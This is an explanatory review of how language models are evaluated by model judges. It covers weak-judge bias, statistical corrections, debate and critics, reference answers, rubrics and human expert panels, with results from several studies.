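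Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with the true labels on 90% of answers could still bias a model's score by as much as 10 points in either direction, if all its mistakes go the same way. It might add 10 points to one model's score and take 10 from another's, so the ranking is guaranteed to be right only if the true scores differ by more than 20 points. To be sure of the order of two models two points apart, the evaluator would need a judge that agrees with the true labels on more than 99% of each model's answers. A judge is unlikely to make all its mistakes in one direction for one model and in the other direction for its close rival, but the agreement rate alone can't rule out this worst case.

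A judge can also be quite poor and still rank models correctly. If p and q are the same for every model, the score the judge reports is

reported score = (1 − q) + b(p + q − 1)

The judge's score rises with the true score as long as p and q add up to more than 1. A judge that passes every right answer and 60% of wrong ones would give 92 to a model that deserves 80, and 98 to one that deserves 95. The gap shrinks from 15 points to six, so leniency alone makes top models harder to tell apart, but it doesn't change their order. The order can reverse only if p or q differs between models, as p does in the yes/no example, where it falls from 94% for the weakest model to 84% for the strongest.

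Dorner and colleagues showed this with an artificial judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It ranked the top ten models in almost exactly the right order, although it was far less accurate than Llama 3 70B.

### Correcting the scores with true labels

An evaluator can measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of answers, an expert labels a few others that the judge has also scored, and the evaluator computes

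estimate = judge's average score on the unlabelled answers + average of (true label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

If the judge passes 87.6% of the unlabelled answers, and the true labels in the sample average 2.4 points higher than its verdicts, the estimate is 90%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average however bad the judge is. But a bad judge makes it imprecise. With N unlabelled and n labelled answers, its variance is

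variance = Var(judge's verdict) / N + Var(judge's verdict − true label) / n

More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. The second depends on the number of true labels and on how much the judge's errors vary. When the judge is poor, the second term can be so large that averaging the true labels alone would give a better estimate. The usual solution is to combine that average with the corrected estimate, whose weight depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the true labels.

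With the best weight, the judge never makes the estimate less precise, but its help is limited. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels, then

gain ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A gain of 1.5 means that 100 true labels plus the judge's verdicts are as informative as 150 true labels alone. Even an unlimited number of verdicts can't raise the gain above this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can exceed it either, provided the method doesn't model which questions the judge is more likely to get wrong.

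Their main theorem applies this to a judge weaker than the model it evaluates. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2, which means the judge can at best double the value of the true labels.

In the most favourable case, the judge never passes a wrong answer, so its only mistakes are failing right answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's agreement rate is 90%. The judge then fails ten right answers and all ten wrong ones. Half of its fails are mistaken, and the gain is 1.8. As the model's score and the judge's agreement rate approach 100% together, the gain approaches 2.

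### A worked case

A more typical judge falls well short of that limit. Suppose a model's true score is 0.90, and the judge passes 92% of its right answers and fails 52% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 answers, the judge passes 828 of the 900 right ones and fails 52 of the 100 wrong ones. Its agreement rate is 88%, which many evaluators would call good. But 72 of the 124 answers it fails are right, so most of its fails are mistakes.

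The correlation follows from these rates. The judge passes 87.6% of all answers, and

ρ² = (b / (1 − b)) × (p − 0.876)² / (0.876 × 0.124) = 9 × 0.044² / 0.1086 ≈ 0.16

The gain is at most 1 / (1 − 0.16), or about 1.19. With 200 true labels and as many verdicts as the evaluator likes, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error of the model's score |
|---|---|
| True labels alone | 2.1 points |
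| Full correction of the judge's scores | 2.4 points |
| Mixture with the best weight | 1.9 points |

Using the full correction is worse than using no judge, and the best mixture gives the judge-based estimate a weight of only 0.36. A close race requires a standard error of about half a point. To reach that, the evaluator would need 3,600 true labels without the judge, about 3,020 with it, and 1,800 even with a judge at the theoretical limit.

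In the opening yes/no example, the judge is nearly useless for this purpose. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain on yes/no questions can't exceed 1.125 when the evaluated model gets everything right that the judge does, plus more. For the model that gets 90 right, the gain is about 1.01.

### What the experiments found

The theorem gives an upper limit, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain for real models. On MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The gain exceeded 2 only when the judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, where the theorem's condition didn't hold. In many cases it was much lower.

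Results were slightly better on MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark from the founding study of model judges. It covers six models, and its true labels are the majority verdicts of experts on which of two answers is better. With GPT-4 as judge, the gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

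A judge can give more information by stating how likely an answer is to be right instead of only passing or failing it. One test of this used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B, as the judge, assigned to each MMLU answer. The gain rose for every model, but it stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge, and for models slightly weaker than the judge, such as GPT-4. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge.

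The gain was also measured by subject, since a judge that is weaker overall might be more useful in certain subjects. It stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, but exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

These models all date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may have different error rates. But the theorem doesn't depend on particular models, and it applies to a new judge unless that judge agrees with the true labels more often than the evaluated model answers correctly.

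On some tasks, a judge does make fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. Recognizing a refusal is easier than designing a protein, and cheap judges can do well at deciding whether a proof passes. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to these cases. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε no greater than 1, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce it by up to a factor of four. A tenfold reduction would require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes, so a model that is right 95% of the time would need a judge that is right at least 99% of the time.

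The theorem also concerns the score of one model, while a ranking depends on the difference between two. Some of the judge's errors cancel in the difference, so an evaluator can gain precision by choosing the weights for each pair of models together. But each comparison then uses different weights, so one model gets several scores, and the results may not form a consistent order.

### Judging questions the judge can't answer

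In the MMLU experiments, an answer counts as right if it matches the judge's own. In actual use, a judge reads the answer and may be persuaded by it, so it matters how much its verdicts depend on its own ability to answer the question. Tan and colleagues assumed a close link between the two when they built JudgeBench.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge first answered the questions itself and then decided whether three other models' answers were right. The researchers compared each judge's F1 score on questions it had answered correctly with its score on questions it had missed. F1 falls both when a judge passes wrong answers and when it fails right ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 on the questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the others. All 11 judges scored much lower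 on the questions they had missed.

Much of this apparently strong support for Tan and colleagues comes from the judges' leniency. The judges marked too many answers correct, overestimating the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro by 11 to 22 percentage points. Questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, so the evaluated models get them wrong more often too, and a judge that leans towards "correct" will misjudge more of those answers regardless of what it knows. Lin and colleagues therefore controlled for whether the evaluated answer was correct. The remaining correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never exceeded 0.5.

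The judges were also fairly good at passing right answers to questions they had missed. This is encouraging for judging stronger models, because a reversal requires the judge to fail exactly those answers. But a judge that passes nearly everything would get the same result, and such leniency shrinks the score gaps between top models. The evaluated models were also weaker than most of the judges, so they gave relatively few right answers that the judge couldn't have found.

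Lin and colleagues recommend showing the judge its own answer as a reference while it grades. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro it also improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than about half the questions. But it seems a bad idea when the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates, because it makes the judge more like an answer key, which is what reverses the order in the opening example. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may fail a right answer because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong one.

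### Why weak judges often pick the better model

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. They had eight open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from three mathematical datasets. The same models then judged pairs of solutions, deciding whether both were right, only one was, or neither. The large judges consistently chose the more accurate model's solutions more often than the other model's. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of the pairs of models, although many of the models they compared were much larger.

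These judges weren't especially good at individual verdicts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified the right solution 72% of the time when exactly one of the two was right, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so about 60% of the time. If such mistakes affect both models equally, they cancel out over many problems and the better model still ranks higher.

But the judges favoured the more capable model even when its solution was wrong. When only one solution was right, the large judges often recognized it less than 20% of the time if it came from the weaker model, while their accuracy sometimes approached 100% if it came from the stronger one. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. In support of this, they could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from word choice and grammatical patterns alone.

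This bias helps in picking the better model, because a judge that can't follow the mathematics may still recognize the style of a model that usually answers correctly. The bias would also exaggerate the stronger model's lead, whereas an answer key from a weaker model would shrink or reverse it.

It is doubtful that this works among the strongest models. Many pairs in the study differed widely in ability, such as Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 2B, and they probably differed just as much in style. Two top models may both write convincingly, and the one that writes better may not be right more often. In K-Bench, the judges agreed on nearly all of the ranking except the top two places, which fits this explanation. Stephan and colleagues also found that judges had the most trouble recognizing when both solutions were wrong, which is common on problems hard enough to challenge a top model.

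### Judges that age

Some developers train a smaller model to judge, using answers whose correctness they know. Such a model can judge as well as a much larger one, but it learns from the answers of models that existed when it was trained.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, studied what happens to trained judges when stronger models appear. They sorted models into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. They trained three judges, each by a different method, on pairs of solutions from the weaker group. Each pair contained one right and one wrong solution from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style.

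All nine of the resulting judges were less accurate on the stronger group's solutions than on the weaker group's. Retraining on the stronger group's solutions helped in every case. Judges trained on stronger solutions did roughly as well on weaker ones as judges trained on the weaker ones, and sometimes better.

The study covers only mathematics and relatively small judges, but it implies that if an evaluator tests a judge once and then keeps it, the agreement rate measured on last year's models probably overstates how well the judge will do on this year's. Retraining the judge solves this for most models, but it requires true labels for the newest models' answers. For the strongest model, the evaluator hoped to use the judge in place of those labels.

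### Borrowing the judge's error rates

The factor-two limit depends on measuring the judge's bias afresh for every evaluated model. If the evaluator already knew p and q, each additional verdict would add information, and the gain would have no fixed ceiling. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the gain for this ideal case:

gain = 1 + (judge-only verdicts per true label) × ρ²

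In the worked case above, where ρ² was 0.16, the gain would be about 9 with 50 verdicts per label, compared with 1.19 when p and q are unknown.

Small errors in p and q can cause large errors in the estimated score. In the worked case, the judge passes 92% of right answers. Suppose the evaluator believes the figure is 94%, perhaps because it was 94% for an earlier model, and has so many verdicts that the true labels barely affect the estimate. The estimate of the model's score then falls from 90% to about 86%. A two-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a four-point error in the score, enough to change the order at the top of most rankings. The findings of Singh and colleagues suggest that these rates shift as models improve, so reusing rates from an older model is risky.

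Shen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the evaluator sets limits on the judge's error rates instead of fixing them. The limits could come from outside knowledge, but they take them from the labelled sample, as the range in which each rate lies with 75% probability. They then find the model score and error rates, within those limits, that best fit all the labels and verdicts. The resulting estimate is more stable but slightly biased, so the theorem about unbiased methods doesn't apply to it.

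In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group cut it by at most about 30%, when true labels were scarce. That improvement is useful, equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels, but the method still requires some true labels. In the main tests, the judges were also much larger than the models they evaluated. Llama 3.1 8B judged a 0.5B Qwen model, and Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca-7B. These tests therefore don't show how the method performs when the judge is the weaker model.

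Accepting some bias is also riskier in a ranking than in a single score. If the limits are wrong, the resulting error doesn't disappear as the evaluator collects more data, and it may be larger for one model than for its rival. That error is probably tolerable when a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives unsafe answers 3% or 4% of the time, but not when an evaluator is trying to separate two models that are one point apart.

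## Ways to help a weaker judge

The limits on weak judges apply when a judge must decide alone whether an answer is right, and evaluators can make that job easier. They can ask the judge to estimate a model's capability from how it solves easy problems, have a strong model criticize each answer before the judge rules on it, or give the judge an expert's answer or checklist to compare with. Each method has helped weaker judges in experiments, sometimes by a lot. But the first needs good enough test results from older models, the second a good enough critic, and the third a good enough expert. None has yet reliably ranked two nearly equal models.

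### Comparing solutions to easy problems

Top models that all solve every problem on a test get the same score, but their solutions may differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether a judge can predict how well a model will do on hard problems by reading its correct solutions to easy ones.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To predict the ability of eight new models, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. A problem counted as easy if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. The judge saw solutions to at most 100 easy problems in each of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The solutions included the model's reasoning and any commands it had run. The researchers used item response theory to measure each model's true ability on the harder problems, and didn't show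 the judge those results.

The judge was one of the three strongest reference models. It read two correct solutions to the same problem and judged which came from the more capable model. It compared every new model with every reference model, and the reference models with each other, always in both orders.

The comparisons between reference models calibrate the judge, because the researchers already know how capable those models are. The method assumes that

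log(wins / losses) = k × (ability of A − ability of B)

Wins are the comparisons in which the judge prefers A, and k measures how sensitive the judge is to a difference in ability. If the judge prefers the stronger of two reference models one unit apart 73% of the time, k is about 1. Suppose it also prefers a new model to a reference model of ability 0.5 in 88 of 100 comparisons. The log of 88/12 is about 2, so the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

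A less sensitive judge can give the same estimate. If it prefers the stronger reference model only 62% of the time, k is about 0.5. The judge would then prefer the new model in about 73 of 100 comparisons, and dividing the log of 73/27 by 0.5 again puts the new model two units above the reference. The judge doesn't have to be right very often, as long as the evaluator knows how often it is right. But dividing by a small k also magnifies any error in the judge's preferences.

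The final estimate is a weighted average over all reference models and tests. The table gives its mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, along with the errors of three simpler methods. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

| Method | All subjects | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
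| Length, word choice and similar features | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Judge scores one solution at a time | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Judge compares two solutions | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Pairwise comparison had the lowest error in every subject. In the study's significance tests, which also penalize unstable predictions, it beat the baseline for all subjects combined, but among individual subjects it did so only in coding and cybersecurity. In those two subjects, models work through many steps and commands, so two correct solutions can differ in more ways.

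### Why the limits on weak judges don't apply here

This result doesn't contradict the factor-two limit, because the judge never has to decide whether an answer is right. Answer keys and tests had already determined that before the judge saw the solutions.

In one of the study's examples, the judge identified the stronger model without fully understanding its answer. On a textbook question about quantum mechanics, the weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, preferred GLM-5.2's answer because of the derivation, whichever answer came first, but didn't notice a mistake in the derivation. When it scored the answers separately, it gave both a 6 out of 10. Stephan and colleagues found a similar preference for the stronger model's solutions, which made judges unreliable at recognizing correct answers. Here the preference is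 useful because the aim is to identify the stronger model.

The factor-two limit also covers only unbiased methods, and this method can be biased. It needs no true labels for the new models' hardest answers because it assumes that the judge's preferences reflect ability in new models as they did in the reference models. It does need measures of the reference models' abilities, which in practice would have to come from tests that could still tell those older models apart. Removing strong reference models harmed the predictions more than removing weak ones.

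### When new models work differently

The assumption failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the judge and all the references predated them. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new models of the older type and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding their reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text may explain part of the failure. With only five models, however, the reduction could be chance.

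This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to identify the strongest model, because a new training method can put a model far ahead of its rivals and also change how it writes. An evaluator who had calibrated the judge on models from 2024 would have missed the largest jump in mathematical ability in the period.

When new models worked much like their predecessors, the error didn't grow as their ability moved further beyond that of the strongest reference model, whereas the simpler methods got worse. But the reference models have to be recent. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023.

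Pairwise comparison also beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models tested: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It did so even though the judge couldn't see the models' full reasoning, which their developers don't reveal. This is encouraging, but the baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the average older one. For open coding models, hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62.

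The method probably isn't precise enough to order the top models. An error of 0.14 in coding means a typical estimate is off by nearly 0.4 units. The three strongest coding models the study tested from early 2026 had abilities of 1.91, 1.70 and 1.46, so errors of that size could easily change their order. If the judge erred in the same direction for all three, their order would not change, but the study doesn't report how well the estimates rank the models. The judge also never compares two new models directly, though doing so might separate them better.

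Another test in the study is closer to the situation of judging the strongest models. In the main experiment, some weaker models failed problems that counted as easy, and those problems may show the clearest differences between strong and weak solutions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that every reference model and every new model had solved. The judge's error rose from 19% of the baseline's error to 49%. It was still only 19% in coding but was 118% in science, where the judge did no better than the baseline.

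Adding more problems may not solve this. It sometimes made the predictions worse, which suggests that the judge was repeating the same mistakes. Averaging three judges usually helped little. Judging a half-year's models costs $55 to $105, so cost isn't much of an obstacle. A bigger concern is that developers could train a model to write the kind of solution that judges associate with ability, such as a full derivation where a short answer would do.

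### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate tries to help a weaker judge decide whether a particular answer to a hard problem is right, which comparing easy solutions can't show. In its original form, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and the judge chooses between them. The hope is that a flaw is easier to check than to find. If one model claims that a faulty program works, its opponent can name an input on which it fails. The judge then only has to trace the program on that input, which it may be able to do even if it couldn't have written the program or found the flaw.

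Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and tested it on image classification, where debaters revealed parts of the evidence to a limited judge. Later results were mixed, according to the review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The gains shrank when the judge could read it too, so part of the benefit came from the debaters quoting evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains.

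An evaluator of frontier models can usually see the whole answer but still can't tell whether it is right. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other games for supervising stronger models. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the supervised model, but all four games became less successful as the supervised model grew stronger.

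### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a looser form of debate. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Over two rounds, each argues for what it believes without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and a weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. This debate is compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. Earlier experiments often made models defend answers they thought were wrong, which could make consultancy look worse than it is.

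The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Exact checks supplied the true labels for both. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by marking every solution right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain over consultancy |
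|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |

Only the first three of the five gains are statistically significant, though the study could have missed a gain of three to five points. The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, because it did better in consultancy with them. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through an example itself, which seems to have led it to reject too many correct solutions.

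Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held for the two pairs that didn't benefit. When gpt-oss-20B ruled correctly in consultancy, it had done some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what the two sides had said. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also can't fully separate it from general capability, because the pairs that benefited were the most capable ones.

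Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge passed by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that it failed stayed about the same. This matters for ranking because passing wrong solutions shrinks the measured gaps between models. A judge that passes 92% of right solutions and fails 52% of wrong ones would report a true gap of two points as 0.88 points. If a critic helped it fail 62% of wrong solutions, the reported gap would be 1.08 points.

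Opus 4.5, by contrast, tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve, which is the mistake that makes a weaker judge rank stronger models in reverse order. Showing it the critic's opinion along with the solution raised the share of correct solutions it accepted by 33 percentage points, and the share of wrong ones by about 9.

The judge did as well after seeing only the solution and the critic's initial opinion as it did after a full debate, so the arguments themselves added little. A second proposer was not an adequate substitute for the critic. An evaluator can therefore skip the debate and ask for a single critique, which takes less compute.

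Giving a judge a critic can help more than using a stronger judge. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.83 after a debate, while the much larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.81 after consultancy and 0.84 after a debate. So when the judge had a critic, replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters made almost no difference.

### Who criticizes the strongest model?

In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had mostly adopted the critic's verdicts, so the critic's ability now limits the accuracy of the result. Judging the strongest model this way requires a critic that can find that model's mistakes, and the best candidate is another copy of the same model. The strongest model then comes close to checking its own work, with a weaker model confirming the objections. Any mistake the strongest model makes both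 when solving and when checking will go unnoticed. The critics in the study mostly erred in this way, endorsing wrong solutions more often than they invented flaws.

When two models are ranked with a copy of each as its own critic, the better critic finds more mistakes, so its model loses more points. That could put the stronger model second. Using one critic for both avoids this, but a critic from either developer may be more lenient towards that developer's model. A neutral critic from a third developer would probably be weaker than both models. The study doesn't compare these arrangements, and all its judges came from the same developers as the models they judged.

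It is unclear whether any of this works for tasks without exact checks, such as judging a research plan. A critic can show that a program is wrong with a single input, but an objection to a research plan may be as hard to judge as the plan itself. Researchers have worried about this since the early work on debate, because a persuasive argument can be too complicated for the judge to evaluate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who ran the 2026 study, leave open-ended tasks to future work.

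### Giving the judge the right answer

Unlike the critic, a human expert can supply an answer that doesn't come from the models under evaluation. The judge then compares the model's answer with the expert's, which is much easier than working out whether the model's answer is right.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer, with the professionals marking the finance answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then had five of the models judge the rest. Each model judged with no reference, with its own answer as the reference,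 and with the expert's answer as the reference.

The table covers the questions the judge had answered wrongly, which is the situation a judge faces when grading a stronger model. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the judge and experts always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
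| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The judges were close to useless on these questions without the expert's answer. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, when given that answer, agreed with the experts far more than GPT-4o did without it. The expert's answer made less difference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, raising its kappa from 0.46 to 0.59. The models are old and some of the samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

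The results also give reason to doubt Lin and colleagues' advice to show judges their own answers. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, seeing its own answer as a reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly.

A judge can do worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. To test this, Krumdick and colleagues changed the experts' answers to reach wrong conclusions. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 when given the expert's answer, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when given the altered answer. Such errors also occur in practice, as the researchers found when they reviewed 40 of the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench and 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

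### How strong the expert has to be

A model can write the reference if people check it. On the same questions, GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct gave a kappa of 0.61, nearly as high as with the experts' own references. An evaluator could therefore have the strongest model answer first and ask experts to check its answers, which they may be able to do even for questions they couldn't have answered themselves. However, a judge shows more self-preference when its own answer is the reference, according to Krumdick and colleagues. They recommend at least checking every reference but leave the side effects of model-written references to later work.

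The reference still has to be correct, though. If a judge follows it strictly, the expert's answer decides the grade, and a stronger model loses points wherever it is right and the expert is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges recognize a wrong reference and overrule it, but in most cases where a judge passed an answer against a wrong reference, the judge had simply made a reasoning error.

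### Rubrics for open-ended work

Many tasks have no single right answer to compare with, so experts can write a rubric that splits the judgement into smaller ones. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks, has 15 to 40 weighted rubric items per task. The judge decides which items an answer satisfies, and the score is the total weight of those items. The judge also sees examples that human experts have assessed, which show it how strictly to mark.

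A rubric has to fit the question. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics people wrote for a specific question helped judges tell good answers from bad ones better than general rubrics or no rubric. Models tended to write generic rubrics, which worked less well. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), judges choosing between two answers sometimes became less accurate when using a rubric that a model had written from the question alone. In one comparison, such a rubric gave 42.9% accuracy, while a procedure that repeatedly refines the rubric gave 72.4%. On JudgeBench, this procedure increased the average rubric from about seven items to about 20.

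With a good rubric, a weaker model can grade about as reliably as an expert. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, had two experts and several models check answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against expert rubrics on 101 tasks. The small model o4-mini agreed with the experts with an average kappa of 0.603, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. *PRBench* uses o4-mini as its judge because it is cheap. This result is the best evidence that a rubric can make up for a judge being weaker than the models it grades. But it shows agreement only on individual items, and the experts' own agreement was far from perfect.

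Other tests are less favourable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) evaluates systems that write research reports, using 2,593 rubric items. When giving yes-or-no verdicts, its judges reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against human verdicts, at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. Allowing partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 points.

Some rubric items are hard to check however clearly an expert words them. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges on single rubric items about whether an answer followed its instructions. On the easy cases, the stronger open models reached about 90% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On the hard cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reached only about 56%. A rubric therefore helps a weak judge only as far as the judge can check its items. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that, in three kinds of writing, a weak judge couldn't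 tell expert work from a model's even with a rubric, although rubrics developed for one strong judge also worked for another.

Agreement between judges does not reliably show that a rubric works. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of existing rubrics without using human verdicts. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. An evaluator who saw only the judges' verdicts would have thought the rubrics had improved.

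For the strongest models, the harder problem is what the rubric leaves out. If two models each satisfy 38 of 40 items, they may still differ in something the expert didn't think to include, such as a better approach to the whole task. That earns no credit under the rubric, and a weaker judge may not recognize it. Experts can add harder items, but only if they can still tell which answer is better.

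## Panels of human experts

An evaluator can also have human experts read and judge the models' answers. Experts aren't related to any model, and they have given clear verdicts on research-level work by recent frontier models. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about which of two good answers is better. Sometimes they disagree because they apply different standards, and averaging their marks hides this.

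### How a panel reaches a verdict

The organizer recruits people with proven experience in the subject and usually tests them before they start. The graders see the answers without the models' names, so they can't knowingly favour one company. Each grader marks alone at first, because a discussion can pull everyone towards the most confident person's view. If the marks differ, the organizer can average them, take the majority verdict, or have the graders or a senior expert settle the difference (adjudication).

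The simplest measure of a panel's reliability is how often its members agree, but graders who give nearly every answer the same mark will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical marks, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two marks for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set. Alpha is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that.

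In this example, two graders each mark three answers out of 10:

| Marks for the three answers | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, 5 and 5, 8 and 7 | 0.67 | 10.4 | 0.94 |
| 2 and 3, 5 and 5, 8 and 2 | 12.3 | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| 7 and 8, 8 and 8, 8 and 7 | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

In the second row, a dispute over a single answer pushes alpha below zero. In the third, the graders' marks are as close to each other as in the first, but all the answers are about equally good, so a one-point difference between graders is as large as any difference between answers. A panel that marks the top models may be in this position. A low alpha then means that the marks can't put the answers in order, not that the graders are careless.

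### Professionals compare work from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models and several rivals on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts graded the models on 220 of the benchmark's 1,320 tasks. A professional needs about nine and a half hours on average to complete one of these 220 tasks, which call for documents, spreadsheets, slides or designs. The experts had to have at least four years of experience (they averaged 14) and pass an interview, a background check and a quiz.

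A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained the ranking. The main results compare each model's work with a human professional's. Every model did each task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers didn't alter the models' style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

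Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the human's. It was strongest on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. OpenAI ran the study, so a competitor's model coming first is some reassurance that the company didn't tilt the result towards its own models.

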